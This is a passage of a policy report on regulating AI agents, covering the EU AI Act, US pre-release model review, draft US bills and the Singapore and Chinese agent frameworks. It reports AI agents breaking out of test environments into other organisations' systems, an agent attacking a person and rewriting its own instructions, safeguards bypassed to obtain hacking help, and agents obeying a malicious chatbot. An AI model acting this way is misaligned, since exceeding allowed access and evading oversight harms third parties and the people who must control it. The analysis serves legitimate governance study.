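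The Commission can also designate a model that falls below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Recital 111 include the training data, the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The last two roughly correspond to autonomy and action-space, and are the closest the Act comes to regulating agents as agents. The Commission has confirmed that either can be decisive.

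The Commission's power to designate individual models may become important, because a very capable agent could plausibly run on a model below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Kaplan noted that many of the 2026 Claude models used far less than 10²⁶. The Commission can change the threshold, but designating individual models would be more precise. However, the Commission has to gather evidence about each model and justify its decision, while new models appear every few weeks.

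Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the models from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The risks they must address include cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

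A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the Act. The code counts a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Companies that sign the code promise to keep developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The company still makes that judgement first, but the Commission can now challenge it.

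### What the 2026 amendments postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left most of the rules for models unchanged.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and other practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material |
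| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale before August |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

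The EU delayed the rules because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their regulators. Companies use these standards to turn a general duty, such as "effective oversight", into something they can build and test. These are fair reasons for some delay. But the rules for recruitment agents will now start 16 months late, and at the rate METR measured, agents' time horizons would grow about twentyfold in that time.

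If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption makes sense for a machine produced unchanged for years, but agents change often. A new underlying model would probably count as a significant change, while a new tool or a longer memory is harder to classify. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch recruitment agents before December 2027.

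In the meantime, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives applicants some protection. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk classification, this protection can stop applying when a human actually makes the decision.

### Whether the Act fits agents

The standards are unfinished, so they can still be adapted to agents. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that this is badly needed. They accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but find that it falls short in five areas.

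The Act's accuracy requirement assumes that there is a correct answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and the risk of fraud, and people may disagree about the best result. The robustness requirement is more useful, but Gardhouse and Oueslati think it concentrates on technical backups and neglects slower failures, such as a gradual shift in an agent's objectives.

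The Act's gap on misuse matters most for a user like the kitchen-fitter. Model providers must address misuse, but companies that build agents on their models have only general cybersecurity duties. The attacks that the Act lists, such as corrupting training data, do not clearly include prompt injection.

On privacy, Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act calls for a provider to check a fixed set of data before release, whereas an agent keeps collecting data and carries it from one task to another. The criticism is fair, but the GDPR also applies to agents and addresses much of the problem.

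Their concern about equity is partly that well-off users will benefit most from agents, and a safety law can do little about that. They also worry about biased decisions. The Act's main tool against these is an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but private employers do not have to make one. Neither the kitchen-fitter nor a large private company would need one before screening job applicants.

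The remaining gap is oversight. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that an agent may act too quickly for anyone to follow, and that there may be no safe state to return to after it has placed orders or moved money. They want the standards to require technical controls, such as automatic logging and anomaly detection, rather than rely mainly on human attention. They also want the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for models, to explain what counts as adequate protection against loss of control and who is responsible when several agents cause harm together.

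Nannini and colleagues are more confident in the existing law. They think the EU deliberately regulated what systems do instead of how engineers build them, so that it would not need a new definition for every new design. The Act's definition of an AI system already refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and to effects on the world, which describes agents well. They recommend that a provider start by listing everything its agent can do, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They also say the provider should use software outside the model to limit the agent's permissions, because a model can be tricked into ignoring an instruction.

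This is good advice, and it would make providers consider the actions an agent can take even where the Act's categories don't account for them. But Nannini and colleagues find that some agents cannot comply. If a high-risk agent's behaviour drifts after release in ways its provider cannot trace, the provider cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements.

The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest, since both think the Act applies to agents and that its standards need to address them explicitly. They differ mostly on what to do when an agent doesn't fit a requirement. The requirement should stand in the case of untraceable drift. Nobody should sell an agent for screening job applicants if it can rewrite its own instructions unnoticed, as MJ Rathbun could. Gardhouse and Oueslati have the better argument on the stop button, because a provider cannot comply with a duty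 to reach a safe state until somebody explains what that means for a payment already sent.

### The Commission's powers

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to investigate providers, order them to correct problems and fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). The *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, as amended, caps fines for model providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and fines for breaking the Act's bans at 7% or €35 million.

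The Digital Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. Agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse would normally come under the office if the companies offered them in the EU. National regulators would usually supervise an agent built on another provider's model. The office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. If a company refuses to co-operate, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

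### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model, which gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's requests to AI companies covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

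On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. It had not announced any proceedings by 6 December, when Stanciuc (2026) covered the story in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

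Formal investigations could cause trouble with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Euronews (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should cover fundamental rights as well as hacking and loss of control. Her warning is reasonable, particularly because the EU has postponed the duties that would protect job applicants. But it is sensible to start enforcement with a company whose agents break into other people's computers.

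### Whether the research exemption shelters internal tests

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply to research. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the research exemption means the Commission has no authority over the escapes.

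Pistillo argues for a narrow reading of the research exemption in Article 2(6). The word "sole" excludes a model that also has a commercial purpose from the exemption, and a recital to the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) confirms that other AI systems used in research remain subject to the Act. He also looks to the EU's law on chemicals, which distinguishes scientific research, done with small quantities under controlled conditions, from product development. By analogy, a test whose agents reached other companies' computers would be hard to describe as controlled.

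The analogy to chemicals law helps the Commission, but a court need not accept it. Pistillo notes that the GDPR recommends reading "scientific research" broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. OpenAI and Anthropic could rely on the GDPR just as the Commission could rely on the chemicals law.

Article 2(8) is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that led the break-in, so it could argue that the model never reached the market and the Act never applied. Even Pistillo, who thinks the Act covers many models companies use internally, accepts that testing before internal deployment is probably outside it.

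The Commission could answer that Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach the real world. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan such a trial. The Commission could also argue that OpenAI had already put the prototype into service by using it internally. But the Act's definition of "putting into service" refers to a provider's own use "in the Union", and use there may be hard to show for a test run by an American company.

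A more promising argument starts from the models that the companies do sell. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The company would then be at fault for how it prepared for the test, whatever the test's purpose.

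This argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, than for the prototype. OpenAI might still reply that the tested version was a different model because it was less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. That reply should fail, because otherwise a provider could avoid its duties by changing a model slightly before every dangerous test. Even if the Commission wins, the duty may not extend to a prototype that a company never intends to sell, however dangerous. California's SB 53 avoids much of this dispute by explicitly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The EU could add a similar provision that explicitly covers testing.

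## Government clearance of new models in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, and until 2026 the federal government mostly let companies decide when to release a model. In June, the Trump administration asked to examine the most capable models before their release. Ten days later, it forced one company to withdraw two of them.

### From a voluntary review to a forced withdrawal

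The administration's main worry was hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at it. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that does not need a vote in Congress. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the order told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. A model that scored above a threshold would be a "covered frontier model". Its developer could volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

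On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on Anthropic through an "is-informed" letter, which applies to a single company. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

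The government did not publish the letter or describe a specific threat. Anthropic said the concern was about ways to bypass its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly persuaded Fable 5 to perform hacking tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other models on sale could perform the same tasks and that people who defend computer systems do so routinely, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours before turning to export controls. If Anthropic was right about the other models, withdrawing Fable 5 did little for security, but the government gave outsiders no evidence to compare with the company's.

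Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was doing this at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, news came that the administration had approved a broad launch. The same day, OpenAI's agents, some running on a version of GPT-5.6, began the main part of their attack on Hugging Face. The attack came from a test inside the company, while the government had been considering who should be allowed to buy the model.

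### What changed before Anthropic's models returned

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after switching it off. According to the Atlantic Council's description of the department's letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, co-ordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Mythos 5 would be available only to approved American organisations. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported.

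It is less clear what happened to the fault itself. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says Anthropic added safeguards, while Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Most of the published terms are promises about Anthropic's future conduct. Fable 5 may have been safer when it returned, or Anthropic may just have become more co-operative. Another developer in the same position would want to know which, to decide whether to spend its time on engineering or on talks with officials.

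### Licensing without a licensing law

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Adam Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that published his full argument in August as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration now decides what standards a new model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. A licensing authority makes the same decisions, but Congress has not created one for AI. Conner thinks the review is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 just after the government had shut off a competitor's best models.

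People who usually want less regulation have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order was always going to create an involuntary approval system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it looked more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*).

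Conner is right about the pressure. The word "licensing" was literally correct for Anthropic's foreign users, since the company needed a licence to serve them. It is less certain that every developer now needs permission. Only a few cases are public, and companies do not have to reveal whether they took part in a review, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out. OpenAI later submitted its Astra model, and Sam Altman called the process "productive". A company could still refuse, but at considerable risk.

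Soon after Trump signed the order, Just Security, another legal site, argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to make clearance mandatory without a law authorizing it. But the courts can help only a company willing to sue, and a developer that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model has good reason to comply instead. If it complies voluntarily, a court has no order to review.

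The administration has published no criteria for clearing a model and no procedure for appealing against a refusal, so developers cannot tell in advance which safeguards would be enough. Conner also worries that a president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a powerful model, or hold back one company while clearing a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened, but it would be very hard to find out under the present arrangements. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and access to the courts.

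### The reasons for secrecy and speed

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the end of July and told companies they would not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that models would stay in high-security environments during the 30-day review, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. It also reported that officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

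The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the seven-page framework, the names of the trusted partners, and any records that identified the government's legal authority, then sued. On 30 October, the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

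Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the framework will change as the technology does, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The White House has also said that some of the tests could contain classified information. That is a good reason to hide the tests, since criminals could learn from a published hacking test and developers could train their models to do well on it. But it does not justify hiding the rest of the framework, such as deadlines and appeal procedures, which would teach a hacker nothing useful. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The argument that the framework will change is even weaker, because governments often publish rules and revise them later.

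The public also gets less information than it did. In June, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main unit for testing models, to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order (Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

The administration wants speed for two reasons. Trump called off signing an earlier version of the order because he did not want the government to slow down innovation, which helps explain why the review is voluntary and short. The June withdrawal was fast because officials considered it urgent. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Acting first and explaining afterwards makes sense if people can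 already use a flaw to break into computers, but an explanation is still needed, and Anthropic's competitors have not yet received one they could use.

### Who has to prove what

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about who had the burden of proof. Anthropic thought the government should have to show that the model was unusually dangerous, while the government wanted Anthropic to convince it that the model was safe enough. The burden matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be for a new model. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so a medicine with inconclusive trials stays off the market. Most software can be sold unless someone shows that it is unsafe.

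Anthropic has proposed a law that would put the burden on the government. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would examine the developers and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

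A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer to the rule for medicines. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to submit them for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This is still a lighter requirement than having to pass the tests.

Suppose a company wants to release a model for running agents. Without its safeguards, the model can break into hospital networks. The safeguards have held so far, but testers have had only two weeks to attack them. Expert estimates of the chance that someone will bypass them within a year and do $1 billion of damage range from 1% to 10%. Another month of testing would let the company find and fix any weakness, but the delay would cost its customers $40 million in lost benefits.

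If the developer had to show that the risk was below 1%, it would fail and have to delay the release. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent. The judge would probably refuse to block the release because nobody has defeated the safeguards and no attack is under way, so the company could release the model that day.

The expected damage is between $10 million (1% of $1 billion) and $100 million (10%). The delay costs $40 million, or 4% of $1 billion, so if the extra month removed the risk completely, waiting would be worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster was above 4%. The experts cannot say whether the chance is above or below 4%. Each rule still gives a definite answer, but the two answers are opposite, and either could be wrong.

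An unnecessary delay costs $40 million, while an unsafe release could cost $1 billion and perhaps kill patients. The developer also holds most of the evidence and can most easily gather more. Both are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer of a model this capable. But an official who never has to say what evidence would be enough can block a model forever, so the rule would need a published standard and a deadline.

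### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend a model before having to defend the decision. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

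The table applies each rule to the hospital example.

| | Developer must show safety | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the case | The developer, before release | The Commerce Department, to a judge, before any suspension | The commerce secretary, at a hearing after the suspension |
| If nobody can prove anything | The model stays off the market | The model stays on the market | The secretary can suspend it briefly, but only on a preliminary finding of imminent risk |
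| Likely result | A month's delay | Immediate release | Probably release, unless the secretary reads "imminent" broadly |

The FRONTIER Act would also make the largest developers hire a licensed outside verifier to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. Safeguards count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the hospital example, the verifier might well find the safeguards inadequate, but the secretary could not suspend the model on that ground alone. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix inadequate safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

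Safety advocates were much more critical of Anthropic's draft. Zvi Mowshowitz collects their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin objected that the department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the disaster, and that the draft would require the judge to weigh the harm to the developer but lists nothing to weigh against it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was troubled that evaluators would not need a licence, because developers pay them and could choose the least demanding. He also suggested a fair reason for limiting the shutdown power, which is that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse it. Anthropic was already well aware of that risk after June.

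Both bills would override some state laws, including parts of California's SB 53. Calvin thinks Anthropic's draft would also stop states from suspending dangerous models, leaving only the federal government's narrow power to do so.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino conceded that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed". He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that Anthropic would reconsider them, along with the wording on state laws and ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. He also noted that the draft lets a court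 halt a model's internal use, which even Mowshowitz considers a big improvement on earlier rules.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also criticized the draft, but from the other side. He said its lower threshold for counting a model as "frontier" could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

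Cimino says in his reply that the draft would not replace the government's export controls, which weakens the case for it. If so, the department could avoid the judge by sending another letter like the one in June, and the strict test would protect developers only when officials chose to use the draft's process. The FRONTIER Act handles this better, since its emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It also fits the uncertain case better, because a short suspension gives both sides time to collect evidence. Its weakness is that the secretary must first find that the risk is imminent.

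Neither proposal was close to becoming law. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined bill in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Capability is the trigger, not autonomy

All these measures depend on what a model can do, not on how much autonomy people give it. The executive order relies on a test of hacking ability. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill mentions autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". But the definition describes a disaster to prevent and does not limit how people may run an agent.

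For some dangers, capability is a sensible trigger for government review. A criminal who wants to attack a hospital will give the agent as much autonomy as he likes, so the government has to worry about what the model can do in his hands. However, computing power is a poor measure of capability. By Kaplan's account, most of the 2026 Claude models would probably fall outside the FRONTIER Act. The bill lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends using computing power only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous abilities, incident reports and data on how widely people use the model.

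A test of the model also cannot cover what people do with it later. The government might clear a model after 30 days, and the next morning the kitchen-fitter could connect it to her bank account and stop checking its payments. The reviewers would not have examined either change. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh and the one that interrupted Amazon's service did not need exceptional hacking skills, so a hacking test would not have helped the people they affected. The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), although these are the ones that people can run as agents with no company watching.

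The FRONTIER Act would do somewhat better after release, because developers would have to report any loss of control of a covered model, even one that did no damage. Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would have the government publish voluntary standards for shutting down the systems it covers.

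## Rules written for agents in Singapore and China

Singapore and China have each published a document specifically about AI agents. Both documents focus on what an agent may do and when a person must decide. The American measures depend on a model's capability, so they mostly leave these questions open. Both documents also encourage organisations to use agents and rely on people to oversee them.

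Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* classes the framework as non-binding guidance on good practice.

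The framework has four parts. An organisation should assess the risks and limit them in advance, make particular people accountable, build and test technical controls, and prepare the people who will use the agent.

### Deciding whether a job suits an agent

Some jobs do not need an agent. If the kitchen-fitter pays the same rent every month, she can use a standing order, which an email can't manipulate. For other jobs, IMDA lists factors that affect how severe and how likely a harm would be. The table applies them to her assistant.

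| Factor | Affects | The kitchen firm's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| How much error the work can tolerate | Severity | Little, since a wrong payment costs real money |
| Access to sensitive data | Severity | Customers' addresses are in the inbox |
| Scope of actions | Severity | It can send emails and move money as well as read |
| Reversibility | Severity | It can move an appointment back but cannot recall an email |
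| Access to outside systems | Both | It can reach the bank, and any stranger can reach it by email |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | It chooses its own steps |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Matching an invoice is simple, but judging a disputed one is not |
| Who provides the agent | Likelihood | Another company, whose software she cannot inspect |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | Low, because there is only one agent |

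IMDA does not score the factors or set a cut-off. Once an organisation has limited the risks, it decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. A bank and a small software company can therefore both use the framework, but two firms could fill in the same table and reach opposite conclusions.

In a case study in the framework, the Singapore-based software company Dayos turned such factors into a rule. It replaced its system for handling staff IT requests with an agent, saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

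The agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it finds the likely cause and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

Dayos sensibly keeps the agent away from the most dangerous jobs, but it may be too relaxed about the safest ones. It treats password resets as fully reversible. The company can reset a password again within minutes, but it can't undo what a thief read while logged in. The person who made the request also confirms the agent's solution, which is no protection if that person is the thief. A reviewer checks only a sample of these requests afterwards. An organisation that uses reversibility as a test should ask whether it could undo the consequences as well as the action.

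### Limits and permissions

Like Nannini and colleagues, IMDA prefers limits that hold even if the model does not follow instructions. Blocking an agent's access to a tool is more reliable than instructing the agent not to use it.

The framework recommends giving each agent only the tools and data its job requires, having it follow a fixed procedure where possible, and running it in an environment where the organisation can quickly take it offline. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that the organisation can trace the agent's actions. Its permissions should generally expire, and should not exceed those of the person who authorises it.

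That ceiling is not enough by itself. The agent that interrupted Amazon's cloud service reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, which the ceiling would allow. Restricting the agent to what its job required would have done more to prevent the outage.

Terminal 3, a company in Hong Kong, sets much tighter limits on an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which staff records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and the most it can transfer in total. Salaries and bank details stay in a secure part of the hardware that the agent cannot read, so it works with reference numbers instead. The hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything the credential doesn't allow.

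The cap limits the size of a loss but would not stop every wrong payment below it. Like the framework's other case studies, this one describes what a company has done. IMDA presents no independent evidence of how well the controls work.

### Approval checkpoints

Where an agent could still do serious harm within its limits, IMDA wants a person to approve its significant actions. It suggests checkpoints for:

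- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything else the user specifies, such as purchases above a certain amount

The checkpoint for unusual behaviour would help against the thief who sends the kitchen firm new bank details. Although the firm routinely pays the worktop supplier, a payment to a new account would be unusual, whatever the amount.

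A request for approval should be short and make the risk clear. CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent, explains complex commands in plain language before asking for consent. It can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. Permanent approval saves time, but users cannot foresee every later use, so CodeBuddy can ask again if a similar command looks suspicious.

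The framework is more demanding than most guidance because it also calls for checks on the people who approve an agent's actions. Organisations should record how often these reviewers reject or change an action and how long each review takes. If nobody is available to approve an action, the agent should not take it.

These records are useful but ambiguous. If a reviewer almost never rejects anything, the reviewer may have stopped paying attention, or the agent may make very few mistakes.

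The recruitment company X0PA keeps human checkpoints when customers using its agents shortlist applicants and make a final choice. That is stricter than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which does not generally require a person to approve a decision before it takes effect.

### Testing, monitoring and training

IMDA recommends testing an agent's whole sequence of actions, including whether it asks for approval when it should. Google and several Singaporean agencies tested computer-use agents this way. In one test, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details the application did not need, sometimes because it treated all the information it had as required. In another, the agent in some cases visited arbitrary web addresses when the testers' malicious chatbot told it to.

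Since tests cannot reveal every fault, the framework advises organisations to introduce agents gradually. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, at first limited coding agents to its own staff and to low-risk systems, and did not connect the agents to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

IMDA also wants agents to be reviewed again when they get a new model or tool, or when their autonomy changes. This suits agents better than a single check before release, because connecting an approved model to a bank account would prompt another review.

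Users should know what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and whom to contact when it does. IMDA warns that staff may lose the skill to do a job by hand if agents take over the entry-level work that teaches it. Staff need that skill for oversight as well as emergencies, because someone who has never matched an invoice to an order will struggle to notice when an agent has done it badly.

### The framework applied to OpenClaw

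IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) applies the method to OpenClaw, the free personal agent. It reports that by late April a public database listed more than 400 security flaws related to OpenClaw, over ten of them critical.

IMDA therefore advises organisations not to use the open-source version for critical systems or sensitive data, and individuals not to use it for financial transactions. If the kitchen-fitter wanted OpenClaw to pay her invoices, this advice would rule it out without further assessment.

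For less dangerous jobs, IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles instead of one that can do everything. Each should have its own accounts, have no administrator privileges, and run somewhere other than the user's main computer. A person should approve any external message an agent sends on an organisation's behalf and any deletion of critical data. Software outside the agent should enforce this requirement.

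The agent should also have no access to its off-switch or activity logs. IMDA considers an agent uncontained if it can disable its own off-switch, which is close to the test that would make Mitchell and colleagues' argument against full autonomy workable.

The user then checks that these controls work. For example, she might ask OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and confirm that it shows her what it would delete and waits for her approval. She should also refuse approval to see what it does next.

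The owner of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, followed some of this advice but let the agent publish without approval and work for days with little supervision. Following all of the advice would probably have prevented the attack, but nobody could have forced the owner to do so.

IMDA's guidance is also hard to follow. For instance, it suggests sending the agent's internet traffic through a separate service that adds passwords only when needed. A bank can set that up, but most sole traders can't, and they are among the people OpenClaw helps most. IMDA accepts that users have to trade safety against helpfulness, but it wants them to do so deliberately, not because they overlooked a default setting.

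### China's three classes of decision

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The agencies were the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator; the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation.

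The agencies want clear boundaries between three classes of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that an agent may make with the user's authorisation
- decisions that an agent may make by itself

In the kitchen firm, the owner might be the only one who can accept new bank details for a supplier. The assistant might need her authorisation for a payment above £5,000, but could match invoices to orders by itself. These examples are illustrative, as the document does not assign particular decisions to the classes.

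When a decision falls in the class reserved to the user, she has to make it herself. At an approval checkpoint, by contrast, the agent has already formed a plan, and a busy person can accept it with one click. Meng, in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives*, a legal commentary on the document, calls the three classes a relatively new approach within China's legal system. Earlier Chinese rules on generative AI mostly assumed that a model would make suggestions and a person would act on them.

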